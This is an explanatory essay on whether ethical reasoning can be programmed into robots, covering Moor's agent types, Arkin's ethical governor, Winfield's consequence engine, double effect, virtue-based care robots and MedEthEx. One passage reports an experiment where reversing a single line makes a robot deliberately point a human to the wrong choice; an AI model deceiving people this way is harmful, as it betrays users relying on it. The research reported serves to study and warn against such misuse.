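# Can ethical reasoning be implemented in robot algorithms?

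## What would it mean for a robot to reason ethically, and what makes a situation morally ambivalent?

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines whose own decisions take moral considerations into account, whereas the older question is how people ought to use machines. Its researchers come from computer science and philosophy, and they write about both plain software and robots, which sense their surroundings and exert physical force on them. The field was still small in 2020, when Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues searched eight library databases for *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, followed up the results by hand, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines.

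An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact instructions that turns an input into an output. Anything that can carry out the individual steps can follow it without further judgement. "Season to taste" is not quite such an instruction, because the cook has to judge the seasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through a moral example in numbers, using a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. An algorithm for her choice might multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each drug, and pick the drug with the highest total. If a cure is worth 100, relief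 90 and death −100, then B and C each score 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A scores 90, so Jill should prescribe A.

A computer does this sum instantly, but only after somebody has made two contestable choices: to value a death at −100, and to treat adding and multiplying as a proper way to deal with a life. Philosophers also distinguish a criterion of right, which settles what an agent ought to do, from a decision procedure, which the agent uses to work that out. An algorithm is a decision procedure, and a moral theory could be true without supplying a usable one.

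Every digital robot runs algorithms, even one controlled by a neural network with no moral rules written into it. So the interesting question is whether running some algorithm could amount to ethical reasoning.

### Ada's tablet

A care robot reminds Ada, who is 82, to take her tablet. She refuses, and asks the robot not to tell her daughter. Her refusal may be a free choice or the first sign of confusion.

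Ada is fictional, but engineers have worked on very similar decisions. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) describes how Susan and Michael Anderson, who helped found machine ethics, put a program called EthEl on a small humanoid robot. The program was meant to decide whether to remind a patient about medicine and whether to report a refusal to an overseer.

People who call a robot in Ada's kitchen "ethical" may mean different things. They may mean that it is safe, so it never dispenses a double dose or runs into her. They may mean that it follows moral rules chosen by other people. For example, if her clinic has done the moral reasoning and decided that her family should hear about every refused tablet, the robot just sends the message. Or they may mean that it weighs the moral reasons itself, working out whether Ada's wish for privacy matters more this time than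 the risk of her going without the tablet.

Sharkey objects that researchers often use "moral" and "ethical" for behaviour that is more about safety. This problem starts with how machine ethics is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* quotes the Andersons' description of machine ethics as ensuring that machines behave acceptably towards their users, and points out that this might cover mere product safety. It concludes that weak notions of a machine "having an ethics" fall short of what people would normally call an ethics, and that strong notions may not describe any current machine.

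### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The usual classification of ethical machines comes from the philosopher James Moor, who proposed it in 2006. His 2009 version, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, defines an *ethical impact agent* as any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. His example is the robot camel jockey in Qatar, which reduces the exploitation of children as riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. A cash machine is one, since it must pay out the right amount of money.

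An *explicit ethical agent* identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations, and can reach a reasonable decision when principles conflict. Moor had to take his examples from fiction (Isaac Asimov's robots, with their three laws) and from an imagined future in which a disaster-relief robot decides whom to help first. A *full ethical agent* also makes ethical judgements, but has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for mental states that are about something) as well. A normal adult human is the standard example. Moor thought that robot ethics should aim at explicit agents and leave open whether a robot could ever be a full one.

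Moor distinguishes a cash machine, which acts *according to* ethical principles, from an explicit agent, which acts *from* them. The distinction is helpful, but the line is hard to draw in practice. Tolmeijer and colleagues complain that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that one can dispute whether an autopilot, a stock example of an implicit agent, is an agent at all. The robot that obeys the clinic is also hard to classify. It seems explicit because it stores and consults a moral rule, but it handles only one situation and has nothing to go on when a second rule conflicts with the first. Sharkey finds the same difficulty with robots that engineers have actually built, and suggests that they may belong with the cash machines. It seems best to treat explicitness as a matter of degree. A machine is more explicit the wider the range of situations it can handle, and the better it copes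 with conflicting considerations.

### Programming ethics, training it, or both

Engineers can get moral considerations into a machine through top-down methods, bottom-up methods, or a hybrid of the two. This division goes back to Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach in 2005.

Top-down approaches start from a moral theory or a set of rules. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes how designers try to turn a principle such as Kant's categorical imperative into an algorithm that the machine follows exactly, in the hope that people will judge its behaviour ethical. For Ada's robot, a programmer would specify in advance when a refusal outranks a risk to health.

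In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples that people have labelled, or by trial and error with rewards for good behaviour. Ada's robot might train on thousands of cases in which someone refused a tablet, each labelled with a nurse's verdict, without anyone having to state the rule behind the verdicts.

A hybrid method learns some of the inputs a moral theory needs and then applies the theory. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) gives the example of a machine that learns the utilities of outcomes, which are numbers for how good or bad they are, and applies a programmed theory to them. In Jill's case, the machine would learn the 100, the 90 and the −100 from data, and the calculation would stay the same.

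### Four sources of ambivalence

A situation is morally ambivalent when serious moral reasons support incompatible actions and no answer is plainly right. Many moral decisions are easier. For example, it is clear without any theory that a care robot should not steal Ada's purse. Her request about the tablet is harder for four reasons, which call for different remedies.

Obligations can conflict. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether one should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is not in his right mind. One ought to repay debts and to protect people from harm, but here protection clearly matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* therefore counts this as a conflict but not a genuine dilemma, which requires that neither obligation override the other. Jean-Paul Sartre's student is a better candidate. He felt bound both to fight the Germans and to stay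 with his mother, who had no other consolation. Ada's robot has reason to respect her decision and keep her confidence, but also to protect her health, perhaps by telling her daughter. If Ada is badly confused, her case looks like that of Plato's friend. If she is lucid and the tablet matters little, the robot should clearly respect her wish. The choice is hard in the cases between these two.

Genuine dilemmas can lead a robot that reasons by logic into contradiction. Suppose the robot ought to keep the secret and ought to tell the daughter, but cannot do both. Many logicians who study obligation accept that an agent that ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that an agent can do whatever it ought to do. These principles imply that the robot ought to both keep the secret and tell the daughter, and therefore that it can, which contradicts the assumption that it cannot. To avoid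 this, designers must either make one obligation give way in every such conflict or drop one of the principles. Some philosophers think one obligation should always give way, because genuine dilemmas do not exist. They can fairly reply to any supposed example that one obligation may prevail even if we don't know which.

That kind of not knowing may be *moral uncertainty*, which is doubt about which moral view is correct rather than about the facts. Jill's problem is factual, and a label on the bottle would resolve it. Whether Ada is confused is also at least partly a factual question, and a doctor could help answer it. But if the doctor finds her lucid, no examination can settle how much her wish should count against a serious danger to her health. Acting on whichever moral view seems most likely isn't obviously safe either. The encyclopedia's article on uncertainty describes a case in which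 someone is 49% confident that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and could do those animals massive harm for a tiny human benefit. The more likely view is that the animals lack moral standing, which would permit the harm, but acting on that view alone still looks reckless.

Reasonable people can also disagree about what is right. Philosophers who write about public reason, the idea that common rules must be justifiable to everyone they bind, generally assume that some moral disagreement is deep and does not come from prejudice, self-interest or irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, they take it to arise from the normal working of human reason under fairly good conditions. John Rawls's account of the "burdens of judgment" is the best-known version of this view, though it is disputed. Ada, her daughter and a nurse could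 all read the same doctor's letter and reach different conclusions about the secret, without any of them being morally uncertain. The robot's builder then faces the question of whose judgement should govern, which more careful thinking by any one of the three may not settle.

The least noticed source of moral ambivalence is that people can describe the same facts in morally different ways. Elizabeth Anscombe raised this problem against Kant, who tested an action by asking whether its maxim, the policy behind it, could be a law for everyone. She objected that the test is useless until someone settles which description of the action to test. A robot's designers face a similar problem when they decide whether it should record an untaken dose as "dose declined" or "dose missed". A rule about respecting refusals applies to the first entry, and a rule about reporting lapses applies to the second.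 If the robot stays silent, it is keeping a confidence, but it may also be hiding a symptom from the family. Someone could have a perfect recording of everything Ada said and did that morning and still not know which description to use. Whoever chooses the robot's categories may therefore have made much of the moral decision before any algorithm runs.

### Acting well, reasoning well, and being responsible

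Arguments about ethical robots often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether a robot can act acceptably, whether it can reason morally, and whether it can be a responsible moral agent.

Acceptable action is the least demanding. A simple pill dispenser might treat Ada acceptably for a year without representing any moral considerations. Moor points out that a program plays good chess without consciousness or free will, and asks why a robot should need either to make good ethical decisions. The comparison works against anyone who thinks a machine's lack of consciousness settles all three questions. It works less well for ambivalent cases, because chess has an agreed way to determine who won, while Ada's family has no comparable way to determine whether the robot chose well.

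Whether the robot *reasons* morally depends on how it reached its answer. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on testing the ethical reasoning of AI models, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). A robot shows some competence if it keeps Ada's secret because she is lucid and asked it to. If it keeps the secret because her sentence resembled others in its training data, it shows only performance, even though the daughter hears nothing in either case.

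One can look for the difference by varying the case. A competent robot should take it into account if Ada starts calling it by her late husband's name, but its answer should not change if she only rewords her request. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine leading language models this way in three simulated jobs. Rewording a case without changing any morally relevant feature shifted how often a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points.

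Definitions of competence vary. Libert and colleagues measure only whether behaviour is coherent, a standard that a consistently callous robot might meet. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, test five abilities: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when information is missing. The last ability matters a good deal in Ada's kitchen, because the robot does not know why she refused. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a much stronger definition, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and which current language models do not meet. That definition makes responsibility part of competence, so using May's is clearer.

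Moor suggested judging a robot's competence by asking it for justifications and seeing whether they were as persuasive as those of a good human decision-maker. This test was sensible in 2009 but is much less convincing now. May cites studies in which many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of humans, including the *New York Times*'s ethics columnist, but he denies that plausible-sounding advice proves competence.

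Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, whose definitions Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, distinguish moral accountability from moral responsibility. An agent is accountable for an event if it is the source of the event and the event is open to moral assessment. To be responsible, the agent must also have the right intentional states. Philosophers disagree widely about what moral agency requires. Kenneth Himma requires free choice, deliberation about what one ought to do, and a correct grasp of moral rules in standard cases, all of which he says take consciousness. John Sullins requires only that a robot operate outside anyone's direct control, that its behaviour be complex enough that people have to speak of its intentions, and that it hold a position of responsibility towards others. A good care robot might meet Sullins's criteria but would fail Himma's, even though it does the same things for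 Ada in either case.

So a robot could handle Ada's request acceptably, and for relevant reasons, without being something anyone can blame. Suppose it keeps her secret and she falls ill. Moor says people can hold such a robot causally responsible, and then repair or reprogram it. Ada's daughter would still want to know which person decided that the robot should keep quiet.

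## Can a moral theory be written as a program?

Engineers have written parts of several moral theories as programs and run them on real robots. Someone first had to define words such as "harm" and "duty" in terms a computer can check, and those definitions often settled the moral question.

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from his 1940s science fiction, are a good illustration. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and the third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the other two. A programmer could code this order of priority in a few minutes.

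"Harm" would take far longer. Sharkey asks how a robot could foresee all the consequences of its actions, or even recognise harm. The laws seem to be about immediate physical injury, but a robot can also cause emotional distress, or injuries that appear years later. If Ada's robot tells her daughter about the tablet and Ada feels humiliated, someone must have decided beforehand whether that counts as harm.

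The clause about inaction is harder still. Someone is always coming to harm somewhere, so a robot that obeyed the first law literally would leave Ada's kitchen to look for people to save. The law does not specify whom the robot should look after, how far ahead it should look, or how likely a harm must be before it steps in, so a programmer has to set these limits. Deleting the clause would not solve the problem, because a decision to do nothing also has a moral side, as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out. Engineers building robots have therefore narrowed the problem to a few actions and a few kinds of harm.

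### A filter on proposed actions

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots. He is convinced that such robots can behave better than human soldiers, partly because they don't need to protect themselves and have no fear or anger to cloud their judgement. He does not expect them to behave perfectly.

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a governor that checks each attack proposed by a robot's planning software before the weapon can fire. The governor tests the proposal against stored constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, each written in a logical form that a computer can test. Some constraints forbid an action and others oblige the robot to take it. An attack passes this test only if no constraint forbids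 it and at least one requires it. The governor then compares the expected damage to civilians and their property with a table of how much is acceptable for a target of that military importance. If the governor blocks the attack, it notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and warns the human operator of a possible violation.

Arkin tested the design only in simulation. Its main attraction is predictability. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, notes that if a program satisfies a constraint, it is mathematically certain that the state it rules out will never occur. But this certainty depends on the robot representing the facts correctly. If its vision software labels a farmer with a rake as a gunman, the governor will apply the rules for gunmen to the farmer.

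Sharkey reports three objections to the governor from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. First, Matthias argued that many of the rules are too unclear to apply mechanically. For example, the rules for Kosovo allowed minimum force against a person about to commit an act that endangers life, if there was no other way to prevent it. To apply this rule, a robot would have to judge the person's intentions and work out what else could prevent the act. Second, commanders can override the governor when they consider military necessity high enough, which he said makes it more of an adviser. Third, he denied that the governor is a moral agent, because it can only run its program, whereas a soldier can refuse an immoral command.

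An engineer could answer the complaint about overrides by removing them. A weapon's inability to dissent is not clearly a defect, since a machine that could reject bad rules might also reject good ones. Interpretation is the most serious problem. Nallur holds that no known governor could work out whether a response is proportionate. Arkin's table avoids this problem because officers have already judged proportionality for whole classes of target, before anyone has seen the street where the weapon would be used.

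### Simulating the consequences

Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory instead had the robot predict the consequences of its actions. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) calls the mechanism a consequence engine. It starts from the current positions of the robot and everyone nearby, simulates each action the robot could take next, and scores how dangerous the result would be for each of them. A short rule then selects an action.

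In the worked example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. A score of 0 means safe and 10 means fatal.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

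If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the action that is safest for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the robot should move ahead and to the right, and bump into her. The rule gives the human absolute priority, as Asimov's laws do, so the robot would accept a danger of 10 for itself to reduce hers from 5 to 4.

The researchers tested the idea with small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot played the human. It could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it, turning only to avoid obstacles. The consequence engine ran twice a second and looked ten seconds ahead, which left time to simulate about 30 possible actions. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the simulation ran on a laptop. The researchers had also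 programmed the layout of the arena in advance, so the robot could not have coped with a change in it.

With one proxy human, the robot succeeded in every run. It left its own route and drove into the other robot's path, which made the other robot swerve away from the hole.

The researchers then sent two proxy humans towards the hole at once, from the same distance. They gave the robot no rule about whom to save first. Winfield (2014) explains in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that they thought ethicists should choose such a rule and wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. In 33 runs, it saved one proxy human 16 times, both 3 times, and neither 14 times. In the runs where it saved neither, it had time to save one, but it started towards one, turned towards the other, and arrived too late for both.

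The robot dithered because the engine re-evaluated the situation every half-second and nothing in the program made the robot finish what it had started. Its successes were partly luck. No two runs began in exactly the same way, so sometimes the engine detected danger to one proxy human slightly earlier, and the robot set off before the engine detected danger to another.

The two proxy humans were alike in every way the robot could detect, so saving either would have been fine. The robot could have picked one at random, as long as it then stuck to that choice, so its 14 failures do not show that algorithms cannot handle moral dilemmas. A reader pointed out that Asimov had already given his later fictional robots a random factor for this purpose. Winfield himself admitted, in reply to another reader, that talk of the robot changing its mind was too anthropomorphic, and the same is true of describing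 it as torn between two duties.

The trials show that a program which picks the best action at each moment can do worse than a cruder one that picks a person and sticks with that choice. They also show that leaving a moral question open in the code has consequences, since it led to the "deaths" of both proxy humans in 14 runs. A coin toss would not help in Ada's case, though, because the reasons for keeping her secret and the reasons for telling are of different kinds, and nobody has shown that they are equally strong.

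### Asimov's order of priority, and a shell game

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the method to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, to find out whether a robot could follow Asimov's three laws in the right order. One NAO again played the human and could give spoken orders.

The robot behaved as intended in all four set-ups. When its default destination was dangerous, it went to the safe place instead. When the proxy human ordered it to the dangerous place, it obeyed. When the proxy human walked towards danger, the robot moved into its path, although this brought the robot closer to the danger. When the robot had orders to go elsewhere while the proxy human walked towards danger, it stopped the human before carrying out the order.

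The programmers made this possible by defining "harm" very narrowly. They built in the assumptions that the human walks in a straight line, stops within half a metre of an obstacle, likes having orders obeyed, and is safer the further she is from one dangerous spot. Under their settings, which they call arbitrary, the human counted as safe enough if the simulation predicted she would end up more than about 36 centimetres from that spot. This works in an arena with one hazard at a known location, but in Ada's kitchen, the risk of humiliation can't be measured by her distance from any spot.

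The dithering came back when the group tested the humanoid with two proxy humans. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports that the robot switched from one to the other in three of five trials, and calls it "pathologically indecisive". The same article describes a more promising extension, in which the robot calls out "danger!" and, if the human answers that she has understood, reclassifies her as responsible and lets her walk on. This respects informed choice only crudely, because the robot counts any human who gives the right answer as informed.

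In another experiment, from *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), the robot helped a human play a version of the shell game, in which a player must guess which cup hides a ball. Two places on the floor stood in for the cups, and only the robot knew which was correct. It could do nothing, go to either place, or point to either place, and it assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed. For each of these five actions, the robot predicted where it and the human would end up, and gave itself and the human separate scores that rose with their distance from the wrong place.

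The ethical version of the robot maximised the human's score. When the human headed for the wrong place, the robot waved its arms and pointed to the right one. The researchers then changed the one line of code that set whose score to maximise. When the robot maximised its own score, it took the correct place for itself. When it maximised the human's score multiplied by −1, it pointed to the wrong place whenever the human was about to win.

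Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent the misuse of ethical robots, and that laws are needed as well. Nallur adds that a typing error could reverse such a robot's priorities without anyone intending it. In this robot, the method for predicting people was elaborate, but the morality took up one line. A human swindler also relies on knowing what people want and whom they trust, but few people could turn from friend to swindler through a change as small as a reversed sign.

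Winfield writes in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) that his robot follows a simple form of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results, and that it can neither choose its rules nor justify its decisions. He still classes it as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, because it models consequences and applies an ethical rule to them, though Sharkey would rather group it with cash machines.

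### The principle of double effect

Neither the governor nor the consequence engine takes account of intentions, which many people think matter. They distinguish a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine to relieve her pain, knowing that it may shorten her life, from one who gives it to kill her. The principle of double effect is the traditional attempt to say when an agent may cause a harm that it foresees but does not aim at.

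Martin Mose Bentzen published a formal version of a moral principle in 2016 but did not provide a program to run it. HERA, a project by Felix Lindner and colleagues, represents ethical principles as logical formulae and a case as a diagram of which actions cause which effects. A computer can then test whether an action satisfies a given principle, and designers can compare the results of applying several theories to the same case. Nallur notes that a person has to draw the diagram and that the machine cannot revise it when new information arrives.

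Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, give the most detailed conditions. An agent may perform an action with good and bad effects if:

1. the action is not forbidden in itself;
2. its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount;
3. the agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones;
4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones; and
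5. the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act this way.

The formal version leaves out the fifth condition because reasoning about what an agent would have preferred is very hard for computers. For the second condition, the program gives each effect a numerical value at each moment, up to a chosen time limit, and adds up the values.

To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program deletes all its information about the things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still comes about. If it does not, the bad effect was a means. They illustrate this with a stone that breaks a window; without the stone, the window stays whole. They admit that the definition is "far from perfect" and becomes unintuitive when both effects involve the same object. It was good enough to simulate several trolley problems that psychologists have put to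 people, in which someone must decide whether to cause one death to prevent several.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that double effect avoids the dispute between moral theories, because people's answers to such problems tend to fit it whatever their background. That is a good reason to expect people to accept a robot that follows it, though a widely shared principle could still be mistaken. The dispute also still affects the program's inputs. The program needs a list of forbidden actions, which duty-based theorists disagree about, and a scale of good and bad results, which consequentialists disagree about. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), a later application of the automated doctrine, also takes both for granted.

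### Ada's tablet under three rules

Suppose Ada's robot maximises the expected value of the outcome, calculated as in Jill's case. Its designer decides that a serious illness is worth −100 and a broken confidence −5. A doctor estimates that the missed tablet carries a 2% risk of serious illness, which would fall to 0.5% if the daughter knew. Silence then scores 0.02 × (−100) = −2, and telling scores 0.005 × (−100) − 5 = −5.5, so the robot keeps the secret. If the designer had put the broken confidence at −1, telling would score −1.5 and the robot would call the daughter. Medical evidence can support the doctor's percentages, but not the designer's choice of −5 over −1.

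A duty-based rule does not need the numbers. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a simulated care robot with two such rules: do not disobey the resident's instructions, and report any resident who acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medicine. If Ada acknowledged the reminder and then asked the robot to keep quiet, the rules conflict, and the designer has to rank them. If obedience comes first, the robot will keep quiet even if the tablet is keeping Ada alive, and if reporting comes first, it will report her whatever she asks. A sensible designer would add an exception for residents who are too confused to decide, but would then have to define how confused that is, perhaps by a score on a memory test.

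Double effect requires the designer to supply a list of forbidden actions as well as a scale of values. Suppose that telling the daughter is not on the list, and that the tablet matters enough for the benefits to clear the threshold. The verdict then depends on whether the harm is a means, and that depends on how the designer described it, which is Anscombe's problem again. If the designer entered the harm as "the daughter learns Ada's secret", the robot must keep quiet, because the daughter can only help once she knows, and so the harm is a means. If the designer entered it as "Ada feels betrayed", the robot may tell the daughter, because her help does not depend on how Ada feels, and so the harm looks like a side effect.

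The formal test makes the problem worse. Because Ada's feeling of betrayal involves Ada, the program deletes every fact about her and can no longer infer that she will take her tablet. Read literally, the test treats any harm to Ada as a means to any later benefit to her, so a robot that applied it strictly could never risk upsetting her for the sake of her health.

People get most of their own values from others, so it would be unfair to object merely that people supplied these inputs. Designers can also use a program to see what their values imply, such as that whether the robot keeps Ada's secret depends on whether a betrayal counts for more than a point and a half. But the inputs include a description of the case, and none of the three programs could detect that something was missing from it. If Ada refused the tablet because it makes her dizzy, and nobody gave the robot a category for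 side effects, it would calculate as before.

### Programming a character

In virtue ethics, one decides how to act by considering what a good person, someone honest, kind and sensible, would do. Ramanayake and Nallur concede that this approach is inherently imprecise and hard to program. Their care robot therefore borrows two of its ideas: that character matters in moral evaluation, and that one learns to act well from good examples.

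The robot has three adjustable traits, which are its concern for the resident's autonomy, its concern for her wellbeing, and its willingness to take risks. It normally follows the two rules about obeying and reporting. But it also has a store of past cases, with the opinions of a care practitioner who has more than ten years of experience. If the three most similar cases favour breaking a rule, the robot checks whether the likely results fall within limits set by its character, and breaks the rule if they do. (How robots can learn from such judgements is the subject of the next section.)

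The researchers simulated a resident who keeps postponing and acknowledging reminders without taking the medicine. They varied the medicine (a painkiller, blood-pressure tablets or insulin) and the number of doses already missed, and tested robots with four different characters. When the medicine was insulin, all four robots alerted a care worker at the first opportunity. When it was a painkiller and the resident had missed no earlier doses, the robots responded differently. A robot with high concern for autonomy and a willingness to take risks reminded the resident twice more and then only recorded the missed dose. A robot with high concern for wellbeing alerted the care worker. A cautious robot with high concern for autonomy kept reminding the resident.

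Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour in each case from 1 to 5, and 47 of the 48 ratings were 3 or higher. These ratings are weaker support than they appear because the researchers had asked the ethicists to take the robot's character into account. One ethicist gave middling marks to two autonomy-minded robots for alerting a care worker about a resident who had already missed two doses of blood-pressure medicine. The ethicist thought robots with that character should have overruled the practitioner. The ratings therefore partly measure whether a robot acted in character, which a consistently reckless robot could do.

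The designers again chose the values behind the traits themselves. On their scale for autonomy, obeying the resident scores 1, recording a lapse 0.5, reporting her to a care worker −0.7, and physically restraining her −1. Many people would score a call to a care worker much further from physical restraint. The adjustable traits let a care home choose a character that suits it without rewriting the program. But it is not obvious that the care home, rather than Ada, should choose how much her autonomy counts.

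Researchers also disagree on what a program for virtue would look like. *Bounded Morality* (2026), a mathematical account of moral theories as ways of computing, defines virtue as a learned habit of response that doesn't involve simulating the future. The agent does all its computation during training, so it can act fast but is sensitive to changes in context. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot estimates the value of each option before it acts, so it would hardly fit this definition.

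*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a research agenda for machines that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, recommends giving each virtue a separate objective. Designers can then see when a machine is sacrificing honesty for kindness, for example, which a single total would hide. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) raises the related concern that designers who teach ethics by attaching rewards to outcomes have more or less chosen consequentialism without arguing for it. It proposes a separate ethics module that reasons about what the agent ought to do.

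### Rules, results and promises in a simulated rescue

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares programmed moral theories in a simulation of a rescue vehicle on a grid. The grid contains five victims, each of whom must be reached within a time limit, and several hazard zones that the vehicle is not supposed to enter. A user assigns the vehicle one victim, but it can carry two and may come across others on the way.

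Five programs ran on the same 1,000 random scenarios. An "amoral" program goes straight to the assigned victim. A utilitarian program makes a detour for a nearby victim whenever that improves its score. The score adds 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracts 100 for each death and smaller amounts for time and exposure to hazards. A deontic, or duty-based, program keeps out of the hazard zones and searches only for the assigned victim. A fourth program makes detours but keeps out of the zones. The fifth, called "dutiful", does the same but makes at most one detour, and only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

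When crossing a hazard zone also took extra time, the dutiful program saved the most people on average. It rescued the assigned victim in 81.2% of scenarios, almost the same as the deontic program's 81.3%, while the amoral program did so in 72.6% and the utilitarian program did worst. The promise to the assigned victim gave the dutiful program a reason to finish one rescue before starting another, which Winfield's robot lacked.

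The utilitarian program compares the present with the moment just after it picks up the next victim, and does not count the people who will die later because of the detour. A utilitarian who thought the whole mission through would often have refused that detour, so this result is not a defeat for utilitarianism. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that computer scientists who work without philosophers may implement a faulty version of a moral theory. This program is a good example, since it is meant to maximise rescues but saves fewer people than a rival.

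Muñoz-Avila and colleagues then removed the delay for entering a hazard zone, so that doing so still broke the rule but no longer slowed the vehicle. The amoral program now rescued the assigned victim in every scenario. The deontic and dutiful programs never broke the rule, but they still succeeded in only 81.1% of scenarios, failing in about 189 of the 1,000 to rescue someone the amoral program saved. Whether they were right to stay out of the zones depends on why the zones were off limits. A failed rescue might be justified if the rule protected bystanders from an explosion, but not if it only protected the vehicle's paint. The simulation includes no reason for the rule, so the programs could not distinguish between these cases.

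## Can a robot learn ethics from human judgements?

People often find it easier to judge a case than to state the rule behind their judgement. A nurse may be sure that she should leave one patient alone and press another to reconsider, even if she can't define "harm" or measure how bad it is to break a confidence. Several groups have therefore collected judgements about particular cases and had a program look for patterns in them. This works fairly well where the judges agree, but somebody still has to describe each case to the program, and most of the difficulty with Ada lies in that description.

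### Four patients and a rule

The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson based their first program, Jeremy, on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. It added up the pleasure and displeasure that each action would probably cause. They dropped the theory because it could permit killing one person to save five. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) starts instead from the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. Ross offered only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger, and the Andersons thought this would let people excuse whatever they felt like doing.

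The program MedEthEx was designed to learn a procedure for resolving one kind of medical dilemma from an ethicist's judgements. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to prevent harm, improve the patient's life, and respect the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction, and marks which action is right.

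The program trained on four cases. Each number below is the right action's score on a duty minus the wrong action's score, so a negative number means that the wrong action scored higher on that duty.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A medicine that only eases symptoms, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
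| Chemotherapy that would add some months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, out of apparent depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for a logical rule that is true of every correct example and false of every incorrect one. The team made the incorrect examples by swapping the two actions. MedEthEx produced four alternative conditions, each a set of minimum differences between the two actions. One condition makes an action preferable if it is at least one point better on harm and no more than two points worse on autonomy. Together, the four conditions mean that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to prevent harm to any degree or severely violate the duty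 to benefit the patient.

A simpler program might have given each duty a fixed weight and added up the results, as the calculation for Ada's tablet did with −100 and −5. The Andersons rejected this, and two of their cases show why. In the chemotherapy case, two points of harm and two of benefit outweigh two points of autonomy, so the weights for harm and benefit together must exceed the weight for autonomy. In the antibiotic case, three points of autonomy outweigh four of harm and four of benefit, so the weight for autonomy must exceed the other two together by more than a third. No set of weights can meet both conditions, so full autonomy has to be treated here more like an on/off condition than an amount to be added up.

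The rule also covered the other 14 cases of this kind that the scoring allows. An ethicist could decide all 18 cases by hand in an afternoon, so the program's achievement was to condense the verdicts into a short rule that a doctor can read and dispute, and each part of that rule traces back to a case.

### What the rule needs to know about Ada

Suppose Ada's tablet would prevent some harm but do nothing else for her. Trying again to persuade her to take it then scores +1 on harm and −1 on autonomy. Accepting her refusal scores −1 on harm, and on autonomy it scores +1 if her refusal is not fully autonomous and +2 if it is. The rule favours trying again in the first case and accepting her refusal in the second.

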